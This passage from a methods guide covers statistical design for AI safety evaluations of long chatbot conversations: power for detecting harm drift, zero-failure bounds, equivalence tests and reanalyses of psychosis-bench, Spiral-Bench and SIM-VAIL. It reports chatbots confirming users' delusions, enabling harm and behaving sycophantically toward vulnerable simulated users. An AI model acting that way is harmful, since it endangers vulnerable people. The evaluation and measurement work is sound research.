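A Bayesian analysis should also simulate scores from the priors alone, before using the data. If many of the simulated scores fall far outside the scale, the priors are too wide. The simulation can also reveal coding mistakes. The tidyverse guide describes a heavy-tailed prior on its random effects, but its code applies that prior to the model's cut-points instead.

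Bayesian software will often fit a maximal model when lme4 fails, but Matuschek and colleagues doubt that fitting a model with too many parameters makes sense even then. The ten parameters describing the scenario terms would still be estimated from only eight scenarios, and some of the estimates would mostly reflect the priors.

Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against intervals based on the central limit theorem in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Under the theorem, averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. This approximation can fail when there are only a few yes-or-no results. For example, if model B has no severe failure in any of eight scenarios, tested once each, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0% for its failure rate. A Bayesian analysis that initially treats all failure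 rates as equally likely gives 0.3% to 34%.

HiBayES (2025), a framework and software package from the UK's AI Security Institute, fits Bayesian hierarchical models to AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a tool for small evaluations that uses mainly non-Bayesian methods to avoid priors. The paper acknowledges, however, that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

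### Choosing a method by the number of scenarios

The table below is for claims about scenarios in general. Its boundaries are rules of thumb, since much also depends on how widely the scenarios vary and how unequal the conversations are. The last column gives the width of a percentile bootstrap interval for a mean relative to the t interval.

| Scenarios | Main analysis | Useful check | Percentile interval |
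|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Report each scenario separately and limit claims to those tested | Bayesian model with several priors | 63% as wide with 5 |
| 6 to 11 | Paired differences, with a t interval and a sign-flip test | Mixed-effects model with the slope the claim needs, or a Bayesian model | 77% with 8 |
| 12 to 29 | Mixed-effects model with that slope and Kenward–Roger or Satterthwaite degrees of freedom | Wild cluster bootstrap | 91% with 20 |
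| 30 to 49 | Mixed-effects model with as much of the full structure as the data support | CV3 standard errors, clustered by scenario | 94% with 30 |
| 50 or more | Mixed-effects model or cluster-robust standard errors | Cluster bootstrap over whole scenarios | 97% with 50 |

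## How many conversations a small drift effect needs

With only eight scenarios, none of these methods can reliably detect a small drift effect. Before running the full set of conversations, the team can estimate the smallest effect its study could detect, as long as it has some idea of how much the slopes vary. A slope measures drift only if the design keeps early and late prompts comparable.

### The variance of an average slope

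Take model A on its own, and let its slope be the change in harm score per turn. Slopes may differ between scenarios, and between reruns of the same scenario. Each fitted slope is also imprecise because scores jump about from turn to turn. Together these give

variance of the average slope = [between-scenario slope variance + (between-rerun slope variance + turn variance / sum of squares) / reruns] / scenarios

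The sum of squares measures how far the turns spread around the middle of the conversation. With 20 turns, the middle is 10.5, so the sum is 9.5² + 8.5² + … + 9.5² = 665. For M equally spaced measurements, Raudenbush and Liu (2001) give the shortcut (M + 1) × M × (M − 1) / 12 in *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power*.

Suppose that slopes have a standard deviation of 0.05 points per turn between scenarios and 0.03 between reruns, and that the turn variance is 2.5 as before. For eight scenarios with three reruns each:

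1. Noise between turns gives each fitted slope a variance of 2.5/665, or 0.0038.
2. Adding the rerun variance of 0.03² = 0.0009 gives 0.0047.
3. Averaging three reruns reduces this to 0.0016.
4. Adding the scenario variance of 0.05² = 0.0025 gives 0.0041.
5. Dividing by eight scenarios gives 0.00051, and the square root is a standard error of 0.0225.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design has a stated chance, usually 80%, of detecting. In a large study it is 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero for 80% of estimates to be significant. With eight scenarios, the t distribution raises the multiplier to about 3.26, so the minimum detectable effect is 0.073 points per turn. Over the 19 steps from turn 1 to turn 20, that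 is a rise of 1.4 points on the ten-point scale.

| Scenarios | Reruns of each | Conversations | Standard error | Minimum detectable slope | Rise over 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 0.0225 | 0.073 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 30 | 240 | 0.0182 | 0.059 | 1.1 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 0.0173 | 0.051 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 3 | 240 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.4 |
| 140 | 1 | 140 | 0.0072 | 0.020 | 0.4 |

The original design could therefore detect the slope of 0.1 that model A had in an earlier example, but it would usually miss one of 0.02. Detecting a slope that small takes roughly 140 scenarios run once each, or 80 run three times each. Running eight scenarios 30 times each uses the same 240 conversations as the 80-scenario design, but its minimum detectable slope is about three times as large.

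Rerunning a scenario helps more when estimating slopes than when estimating averages, because a single conversation's slope is so noisy. The best number of runs per scenario is about four if writing a scenario costs as much as running ten conversations, and one or two if it costs as much as running one.

A claim about these eight scenarios alone needs far less data, because it doesn't have to account for variance between scenarios. Three reruns of each scenario could then be enough to detect a slope of about 0.042, and twelve reruns of each, or 96 conversations, could be enough to detect 0.02.

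Comparing two models takes more conversations because the difference between their slopes contains the rerun and turn noise of both, which doubles that part of the variance. If the difference varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.05, the design in the running example can detect a difference of 0.086 per turn. The team earlier observed a difference of 0.325 per ten turns, or 0.0325 per turn. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a study would need about 44 scenarios, each run three times with each model, which is 264 conversations.

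Miller gives the equivalent formula for tests made up of separate questions. In one example, detecting a difference of three percentage points between two models takes 969 independent questions. Few evaluations of long conversations include such a calculation, but *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) does. It compared models with and without an added safety layer, and set a minimum in advance of 197 conversations containing risk for each model. That was enough to detect a change in how often the model responded properly, if the change was roughly as large as one from 50% to 60%. The calculation treats the conversations as independent, so the study would need more if several came from the same scenario.

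### What longer conversations buy

Making conversations longer improves the slope estimate quickly at first, because the sum of squares grows with roughly the cube of the number of turns. These are the figures for eight scenarios with three reruns each:

| Turns | Sum of squares | Standard error | Minimum detectable slope | Rise over the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.5 | 0.0402 | 0.131 | 1.2 |
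| 20 | 665 | 0.0225 | 0.073 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 5,330 | 0.0192 | 0.063 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 42,660 | 0.0188 | 0.061 | 4.8 |

Lengthening each conversation from 10 turns to 20 nearly halves the minimum detectable slope, but going from 20 to 40 lowers it by only about 15%, and further turns barely lower it. Even with infinitely long conversations, the standard error could not fall below 0.0187, because the slopes would still differ between scenarios and between reruns. Doubling the number of scenarios to 16 would lower the minimum detectable slope from 0.073 to 0.048. It would also take less compute than doubling the length, which requires the model to process almost four times as much text.

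Raudenbush and Liu found the same pattern when they planned a study of teenagers' tolerance of antisocial behaviour. With 238 participants interviewed once a year for four years, the study had a 61% chance of detecting the effect they assumed. Extending the study to eight years raised this power to 82%, and recruiting 400 participants for the original four years raised it to 83%. Interviewing the original participants six times a year instead of once raised it only to 79%. They show that extra participants keep raising power towards 100%, while extra measurements raise it only towards a ceiling that depends on how much people's rates of change differ.

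They also warn that these calculations assume the change stays linear over the longer period, which is a strong assumption for a chatbot. If a model's replies worsen over the first ten turns and then level off, a 40-turn conversation has a flatter average slope than a 20-turn one, and the drift may be harder to detect. The last column of the table shows that if the total rise is the same however long the conversation lasts, extra turns make it harder to detect with a straight line.

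A team that pays people to score replies can save money by not scoring the middle of each conversation. Turns 1 to 5 and 16 to 20 are half the replies, but they contribute 582.5 to the sum of squares, or 88% of the total. In the running example, the standard error would rise only from 0.0225 to 0.0230. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* makes the related point that two measurements can capture linear change very well if they are reliable and far enough apart. Without the middle scores, the team could not see the shape of the change, so it should score every turn in at least some conversations.

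### How autocorrelation changes the numbers

The formula assumes that noise at one turn is unrelated to noise at the next. If neighbouring scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further turn, turn noise adds 2.4 times as much to the variance of a 20-turn slope (0.0091 instead of 0.0038).

Autocorrelation matters more for slopes than it did for model A's average score, where differences between scenarios had a much larger effect. With eight scenarios and three reruns, it raises the minimum detectable slope from 0.073 to 0.088. Detecting a slope of 0.02 per turn takes about 245 scenarios run once (up from 140) or about 115 run three times (up from 80). Autocorrelation also makes longer conversations more worthwhile. Doubling the length to 40 turns lowers the minimum detectable slope by about a quarter, to 0.065.

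A mixed-effects model that includes the autocorrelation can recover a little of the loss. In *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies*, Basagaña and Spiegelman (2022) show that fitting a slope to each unit and then comparing the slopes is equivalent to the full model if units differ only in level and slope. The two methods are not equivalent when the correlation between measurements decays over time. In this example, the full model would reduce the turn-noise part of the variance by about 6%, which is too little to change the design.

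### Simulating a design that the formula does not fit

The formula also assumes that every conversation has the same length and that scores are continuous. Real scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, some conversations end early, and the planned analysis may be a sign-flip test or a logistic model. In these cases the team can estimate power by simulation. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* describes the principle, which is to simulate many datasets, analyse each one and count how often the result is significant. For the running example, the team would:

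1. Write down the design, including the number of scenarios, reruns and turns, and any rule for ending a conversation early.
2. Choose a true slope and a value for each variance and for the autocorrelation.
3. Draw a level and a slope for each scenario, then a departure from these for each rerun.
4. Add autocorrelated noise for each turn, round the scores to whole numbers, and replace anything below 0 or above 10 with the nearest end of the scale.
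5. Delete the turns that the stopping rule would have prevented.
6. Run the planned analysis, including any rule for simplifying a model that fails to fit, and record whether the result is significant.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
8. Set the true slope to zero and repeat. About 5% of results should be significant, and a much higher figure means that the analysis is faulty.
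9. Repeat with other slopes, variances and designs.

With 1,000 simulated datasets, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points, counting only random error from the simulation. Errors in the assumed variances can make the estimate wrong by far more. The analysis in step 6 should be the one the team will use on the real data. *Power and sample-size calculations for trials that compare slopes over time* makes the same point about sample-size calculations in general. *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests* (Wickelmaier, 2021) gives worked examples in R.

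Simulating the study before collecting data takes perhaps an afternoon and often exposes problems with the analysis while there is still time to fix them. The statistician Andrew Gelman tells students to "never collect data before doing a simulation study first", in a reply published with Lakens (2025), *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*.

### Where the variances come from

The variances usually come from a pilot or from earlier data on similar conversations. The pilot should use the same simulated user, judge and conversation length as the main study, since each affects how much scores vary, and it should include some reruns. If a team uses only part of an earlier dataset, Miller recommends sampling whole clusters, which here means keeping all the reruns and turns of each chosen scenario.

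A small pilot of 24 conversations with 20 turns each will probably estimate the turn variance to within about 15% of the truth, but its estimate of the variance between scenarios will be far less certain.

Model A's eight slopes from the earlier comparison can serve as pilot data. Their variance is 0.0080 (points per turn)², about twice the 0.0041 that the planning values imply, so the number of scenarios needed to detect 0.02 per turn with three reruns doubles from 80 to about 160. But eight slopes give such a rough estimate of the variance that the right number could be from about 70 to 650.

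*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin for this uncertainty. One way is to use the pilot to choose a variance that the true variance has only a 20% chance of exceeding. With eight pilot scenarios, that means multiplying the estimated variance by 1.8, which raises the number of scenarios needed to about 290. A team that can't run that many could start with fewer and report the smallest effect its study can detect.

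The pilot is a poor source for the effect size itself. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that early estimates are noisy and that researchers tend to follow up the ones that look interesting, which are more likely to be too large. They are also wary of the usual alternative, planning for the smallest effect that would matter, because the true effect may be smaller. They recommend using a range of plausible effect sizes based on outside evidence. Little such evidence exists yet for drift, so it seems sensible to calculate power for several slopes and report all the results.

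### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

When a study has low power, even a significant result can mislead. In the running example, an estimated slope has to be about 2.4 standard errors from zero, or roughly 0.053 per turn, to be significant. If the true slope is 0.02, a significant estimate will usually be one that chance has made more than twice too large.

Gelman and Carlin measure this with two quantities, both calculated only over significant results. The exaggeration ratio, which measures Type M (magnitude) errors, is the average size of the estimate divided by the true effect. The wrong-sign rate, which measures Type S (sign) errors, is the share of estimates that point in the wrong direction. With a true slope of 0.02, the study has about a 12% chance of a significant result. Those results would overstate the slope by a factor of about 2.6 on average, and about 2%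 of them would show the model improving. With a true slope of 0.005, significant results would overstate the slope about ninefold on average, and more than a quarter of them would have the wrong sign.

In one of their real examples, a survey of nearly 3,000 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter (p = 0.015). Known influences mostly change the sex ratio at birth by about one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant estimate from that survey would be about eight times too large on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

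Exaggerated effect sizes remain a problem at much higher power than sign errors do. Sign errors become very unlikely once power is above 30%, according to *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016). The average exaggeration is only 12% at 80% power, but *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) puts it at 58% when power is 40%. In a study of drift, the direction of a significant result is therefore often more trustworthy than its size.

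Comparisons of language models have the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calculated both errors for comparisons of classifiers' accuracy and found that severe exaggeration is likely in underpowered designs. The exaggeration gets worse when the test set is smaller, the true difference is smaller or the models agree less.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which Lakens co-wrote, argues that these two quantities help neither to design studies properly nor to interpret results. It recommends instead testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size, and reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. Gelman replied that the calculations remain useful for understanding what happens when researchers select results by significance. He still recommends them to others, although he rarely needs them in his own work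 because he seldom selects results that way.

Both sides agree that selecting significant results inflates reported effects. Readers of a published study can check for this more easily with the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant, because calculating it requires only the standard error and the number of scenarios, not a guess about the true effect. If a paper reports a slope of 0.06 and the critical effect size is 0.053, the true slope may well be much smaller than 0.06.

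### What "no drift found" requires

An underpowered study that finds no significant drift does not show that the model is stable. Suppose the team estimates model A's slope at 0.01 with the planned standard error of 0.0225. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.043 to 0.063, so the data are compatible with anything from an improvement of 0.8 points over the conversation to a deterioration of 1.2 points.

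Researchers often make the mistake of concluding that there is no effect because a result is non-significant. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. The team chooses bounds, for instance ±0.02 points per turn, or about 0.4 points over the conversation. It then tests separately whether the true slope is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the team can conclude that the slope is small enough to ignore. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the bounds gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided.

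In the running example, the 90% interval is −0.033 to 0.053, which extends well beyond the equivalence bounds. With the planned standard error, the interval extends 0.043 on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would not establish equivalence. If the true slope is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence would take about 88 scenarios, each run three times. If the true slope is 0.01, it would take about 250 scenarios, because the true slope is closer to the upper bound.

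A team that cares only about models getting worse can drop the lower bound. It then needs about 64 scenarios, run three times each, if the true slope is zero.

The result depends on the bounds, so the team has to choose them before seeing the data and explain the choice. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking how small a difference would still change a decision. When neither theory nor practical considerations give an answer, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. That would be a poor choice for safety research. In the running example it would mean bounds of about ±0.073, and the team could call a model stable even though its harm score might rise by well over a point in 20 turns.

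When a slope is estimated precisely enough, it can be significantly different from zero and still equivalent to zero for practical purposes. A study of 1,000 scenarios might find a real rise of 0.006 points per turn, or about a tenth of a point over the conversation.

Even without an equivalence test, researchers can report the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which tested ways of keeping a stored memory consistent between language models, found a non-significant effect of 0.009 in 172 comparisons. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.033 or larger, so the paper treats the result as inconclusive and estimates that settling it would take 10 to 15 times as much data. *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark of conversational memory, averaged repeated tests of the same question so that each question counted once, then calculated minimum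 detectable effects for three null results. It also warns that a minimum detectable effect does not rule out all larger effects. A design with an 80% chance of finding an effect will still miss it one time in five, so once the data are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects can be ruled out.

### When no conversation contains a failure

For rare and severe harms, the result is often that nothing happened. Suppose none of model A's 24 conversations contains a severe failure. If the true rate per conversation is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

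upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a given side effect. For 24 conversations it is 11.7%. The "rule of three" approximates it as 3/n, which gives 12.5%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces much of the discussion of such bounds to a 1983 paper in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

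However, the 24 conversations come from only eight scenarios. The 11.7% limit holds for the average failure rate across those eight, even if some are riskier than others, but it may be too low for scenarios in general. In the extreme case, a scenario either always produces a failure or never does, so the second and third reruns add no information, the sample size is effectively eight, and the limit rises to 31%. The limit for any single scenario is weaker still, since three reruns without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

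Counting replies instead of conversations makes the result look better without adding evidence. With 480 clean replies, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate per reply. But if replies were independent, 11.7% of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one failure at that rate, the same limit as before.

These limits also require the judge to catch every failure. If it misses one in five, the limit for 24 conversations rises from 11.7% to 14.7%. That miss rate is within the range Bentley found for language models judging conversations about suicide risk.

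Ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 independent conversations without a failure, and ruling out 1% takes 299. If the claim is about scenarios in general, each of those 299 conversations may need a different scenario.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* explains how far clean results should shift belief between two possible failure rates. Suppose the team wants to know whether model A fails in 10% of conversations or 5%. Twenty-four clean conversations are 0.27 times as likely under the 10% rate as under the 5% rate, which is useful evidence for the lower rate. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, they are 0.89 times as likely under the higher rate, so they barely help. Making the odds of the 1% rate ten times smaller would take 458 clean conversations.

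The paper's remedy is to find tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. In an invented example, an unsafe model responds harmfully to a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. On ordinary prompts, the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. One harmless response to the test is then as informative as about 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary prompts. If both models responded harmfully to the test 90% of the time, it would provide no evidence either way. A few well-chosen scenarios could therefore be more informative than hundreds of mild ones, but the team would first have to try them on models whose behaviour it already knows.

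## Published studies that generate new conversations

Published studies rarely report the smallest effect they could have detected, but readers can usually count the scenarios, conversations and models, and check which of these the statistical tests used. The studies in this section all generated new conversations with the chatbots they tested. Those chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released newer ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, although the designs are still in use.

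### Psychosis-bench: eight pairs of scripts

Au Yeung and colleagues released psychosis-bench in September 2025. Its 16 scripts form eight pairs, and in both scripts of a pair the same delusion leads towards the same kind of harm. The user states the delusion and the harmful intention outright in the explicit version but only hints at them in the implicit version, for instance by asking which tall buildings in London are open to the public. The first three messages are the same in both.

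The team sent each script once to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o4-mini. That produced 128 conversations and 1,536 replies. From the fourth turn, GPT-4o mini scored how far each reply confirmed the delusion, from 0 (challenges it) to 2 (amplifies it). From the seventh turn, it also scored how far each reply enabled harm, from 0 to 2, and whether the reply suggested seeking help.

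Delusion confirmation averaged 0.91 overall and ranged from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested seeking help.

The paper's main statistical claim is that implicit conversations are more dangerous than explicit ones. Delusion confirmation averaged 1.07 in the implicit scripts and 0.76 in the explicit ones (paired t-test, t = 4.77, p < 0.001). The test uses 64 differences, one for each of the eight models on each of the eight script pairs. But all eight models received the same scripts, so one unusually persuasive implicit script can raise eight of the 64 differences at once, and a claim about implicit wording in general rests on only eight pairs.

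The paper's heat map shows scores by model and script, which allows a rough reanalysis. The averages below are approximate because they use only the readable cells, which cover 50 of the 64 differences for delusion confirmation and 47 of the 64 for harm enablement.

| Script pair | Delusion confirmation (implicit minus explicit) | Harm enablement (implicit minus explicit) |
|---|---|---|
| The Conduit | 0.53 | 0.14 |
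| The Digital Romance | 0.16 | −0.28 |
| The Medical Awakening | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| The Secret Project | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| The Messianic Union | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| The Turing Test | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| The Unseen Connections | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| The AI Sweetheart | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| **Mean** | **0.37** | **0.30** |

For delusion confirmation, seven of the eight differences are positive and the negative one is the smallest. Only four of the 256 sign patterns are at least as extreme, so the sign-flip test gives p = 0.016. The difference for The Digital Romance could become slightly negative if every cell were included, which would raise the p-value to about 0.03. The standard error is about 0.12, compared with the 0.065 implied by the published t-test, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. The finding still holds, but the evidence for it is considerably weaker than p < 0.001 suggests.

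The result for harm enablement is less robust. The published test gave t = 3.54 and p = 0.001, but analysing the data by script pair gives a p-value of roughly 0.1. Much of the average comes from The Messianic Union, in which the user is setting up a cult and, in the implicit version, asks for help with what sounds like a commune. Models also suggested seeking help less often in implicit scripts (1.55 times per conversation, against 2.89). That difference had the largest t-statistic (−7.25) and would probably remain significant after a similar correction.

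The gap between the best and worst models looks reliable for scripts like these. Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed delusions less than Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven of the eight script pairs, and they tied in the eighth, The Turing Test. However, these two models were picked as the best and worst of eight after scoring, so an ordinary p-value for the gap would be too small. Models in the middle of the ranking are harder to tell apart, especially with one run of each script.

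Some of the paper's other comparisons use very few scripts. Grandiose delusions drew more confirmation than erotic or referential ones (in which the user sees personal messages in ordinary events). That result is based on 64, 32 and 32 conversations respectively, but these come from only four, two and two script pairs. Au Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of scenarios makes it difficult to draw conclusions about themes.

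They also argue that longer and more realistic conversations would very probably be even more harmful. The study did not test this, because every conversation has the same length and the user's messages escalate. The paper reports no comparison of GPT-4o mini's scores with human ratings.

### Spiral-Bench and the ChatGPT website

Spiral-Bench is a public benchmark by Sam Paech in which a language model plays a trusting, suggestible user for 20 turns. It has 30 opening messages, on subjects ranging from mania to conspiracy theories, and GPT-5 scores the replies. Kirgis and colleagues, including Paech, used 14 of the openings to compare ChatGPT's website with the API.

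They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in October 2025, each in both places, with the model Kimi K2 simulating the user. They ran every opening once in each of the four conditions, which produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply for four negative behaviours, such as sycophancy and delusion reinforcement, and four positive ones, such as pushback and referring the user to help. Each instance of a behaviour counted for 1 to 3 points, depending on its strength, and a reply could contain several instances.

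The paper averages the 20 replies of each conversation first, then calculates the standard error from the 14 conversation averages. This is the right unit for a claim about openings like these. These are the average points per reply, with standard errors in brackets:

| | All negative behaviours | All positive behaviours | Sycophancy | Pushback | Help referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 1.66 (0.25) | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.81 (0.37) |
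| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 1.98 (0.45) | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.44 (0.16) | 0.85 (0.27) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 0.77 (0.26) | 0.63 (0.18) | 1.50 (0.44) |

The paper's 95% intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. With 14 conversations the multiplier should be 2.16, so the intervals are about 10% too narrow, but this changes little. A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't report differences between conditions within each opening, although all four conditions share the same openings. These differences would probably be more precise than comparisons between separate averages.

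The main results are clear even without pairing. On the website, ChatGPT-4o scored 5.1 points higher than ChatGPT-5 on negative behaviours, with a standard error of about 1.4. ChatGPT-4o also scored 5.3 points higher through the API than on the website, with a standard error of about 2.0. Testing ChatGPT-4o through the API would therefore have given a misleading picture of how it behaved on the website, at least for openings like these.

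Several smaller claims have much less support:

- Kirgis and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5 also behaved differently on the website and through the API. The difference in negative behaviours is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.8, and the difference in positive behaviours is 1.8 with a standard error of 1.0.
- They say that ChatGPT-5 pushed back more than ChatGPT-4o on the website. That difference is 0.13 points, with a standard error of 0.18.
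- They say that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. The ratio is so large because the API figure is almost zero. With the wider multiplier, the interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 1.6 points.

The two research assistants often disagreed. Across all behaviours, the correlation between their scores for the same reply was 0.41, and GPT-5 agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. Random disagreement largely averages out over 280 replies per condition, and the main results stayed the same whichever grader the researchers used. Claims about single behaviours are more reliable for some behaviours than for others. The correlation was 0.68 for help referral but only 0.09 for harmful advice, which suggests that the two assistants had different ideas of what counted as harmful advice.

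The paper also reports that, on the website, ChatGPT-4o's referrals to help peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased until near the end of the conversation. It doesn't test this pattern. A simple test would be to calculate a late-minus-early difference for each conversation and compare the two chatbots across the 14 openings. This would still not isolate drift, because the simulated user's late messages probably differed between the chatbots. Each opening was also run only once, so the pattern in any one conversation might fail to recur, as Pulipaka and colleagues' reruns showed.

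### The endpoint that reversed in two months

Kirgis and colleagues compared their October API results with Paech's from mid-August, using the same 14 openings and GPT-5's scores for both. ChatGPT-4o had hardly changed, but ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour in August and roughly the reverse in October.

A change this large across 14 conversations on each date is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is less certain. The research assistants also graded the October conversations and found about 2.6 times as much positive as negative behaviour, well short of tenfold.

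The cause is also uncertain, because a different team ran the October conversations with its own version of the code, and the judge or the simulated user might have behaved differently by then. A general change in the judge or the simulated user would probably have affected both models, but ChatGPT-4o was stable. The two teams may still have set up ChatGPT-5 differently. Scoring the August transcripts again with the October judge would at least have shown whether the judge had changed.

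The most likely explanation is that OpenAI updated the model. According to OpenAI's documentation, this endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so its behaviour is expected to change over time.

Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that attention to benchmarking for safety and policy is "practically for naught" because a model's behaviour can change so much while its name stays the same. Their evidence is one endpoint that changed and one that did not, both designed to follow the current version. This supports dating every result and repeating tests after updates, but it is little evidence about tests of fixed model versions. The change was also discovered through benchmarking, in August and October.

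### SIM-VAIL: 30 profiles and nine chatbots

SIM-VAIL (Weilnhammer et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is much larger. Its 30 user profiles combine five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intents, such as seeking reassurance or permission for a risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots were released between May 2024 (GPT-4o) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), according to the paper's supplement.

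An earlier version of the paper, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), reports 6,367 turns and over 90,000 ratings of them. There are so many ratings because the judge scored each reply on many separate measures. The study has 30 units for comparing profiles.

#### What the error term allows

The main analysis gives each conversation one score for concerning behaviour, from 1 to 10, so it doesn't count turns as separate evidence. It calculates F-statistics, which divide the variation between groups by an estimate of chance variation. That estimate comes entirely from differences between reruns of the same profile with the same chatbot. With 270 combinations of profile and chatbot and three conversations for each, it has 810 − 270 = 540 degrees of freedom.

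This error term is right for a claim about these 30 profiles. It is too small for a claim about people with psychosis or people seeking reassurance, because each profile has only one prompt. If the prompt for a manic user seeking reassurance happened to be unusually provocative, the result would look like an effect of mania and seeking reassurance.

The published figures allow a rough check of how much this matters. If differences between intents were tested against the variation between profiles, their F-statistic would fall from 26.7 to at most about 2.0, which is not significant. For vulnerabilities, it would fall from 105.7 to at most about 7.9, which would probably still be significant. This check is strict because some of the variation between profiles is likely to be real interaction between vulnerability and intent. Separating that interaction from the other variation between profiles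 would require several prompts for each profile.

The study is strongest in its comparison of chatbots, because each of the nine had 90 conversations covering all 30 profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the most. The earlier version also reports that newer chatbots were safer than older ones, except for Grok. But only three companies, including Grok's, had both an older and a newer model in the study, because the two Gemini models came out on the same day and there was only one Llama model.

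The F-statistic for vulnerability changed from 4.58 in the earlier version to 158.58 in the reply to reviewers and 105.72 in the published supplement. The data were apparently the same, because the F-statistic for the three-way interaction was 1.60 in both the earlier version and the supplement. The earlier version's software probably compared the vulnerabilities within only one intent and one chatbot, a common result of how software codes categories. The reply to reviewers used a mixed-effects model with 810 degrees of freedom, as if all 810 conversations were available for estimating chance variation. This made its F-statistics exactly 1.5 times (810/540) as large as they should have been. All three versions gave significant results, so the error did not change the paper's conclusions, but it could have changed a borderline result.

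#### Whether risk accumulates

Weilnhammer and colleagues' best-known claim is that risk builds up over a conversation. In the earlier version, they tested this with a linear model of the score at each turn and reported F(1, 8060) = 18.77, p < 0.001. The 8060 degrees of freedom exceed the number of turns in the study.

The extra rows apparently come from conversations that the simulated user ended early. The team repeated the last score for each missing turn up to turn 10, so a conversation that stopped at turn 4 with a score of 8 would contribute seven 8s, six of them copies. The model also treated every row as independent. Fitting a slope to each conversation and averaging the slopes within each of the 30 profiles would have avoided this second problem and given a sample size of 30.

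The upward trend might well remain under that test, since the average scores rise for many profiles. It would still not be evidence of drift, because the simulated user was instructed to steer the conversation towards a particular intent, which probably made later messages harder to answer well.

#### What the reviewers asked for

According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected to the repeated scores, so the team continued the shortened conversations to ten turns. The average score for a whole conversation rose by 0.23 points, or 5.4%, and 83.5% of conversations kept the same pattern of change over time. Repeating scores for the missing turns seems to have had little effect on the estimates, although it still inflated the sample size.

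The same reviewer questioned treating a score from 1 to 10 as continuous, but an ordinal model led to the same conclusions. No reviewer asked about the dependence between turns or about generalising from one prompt per profile.

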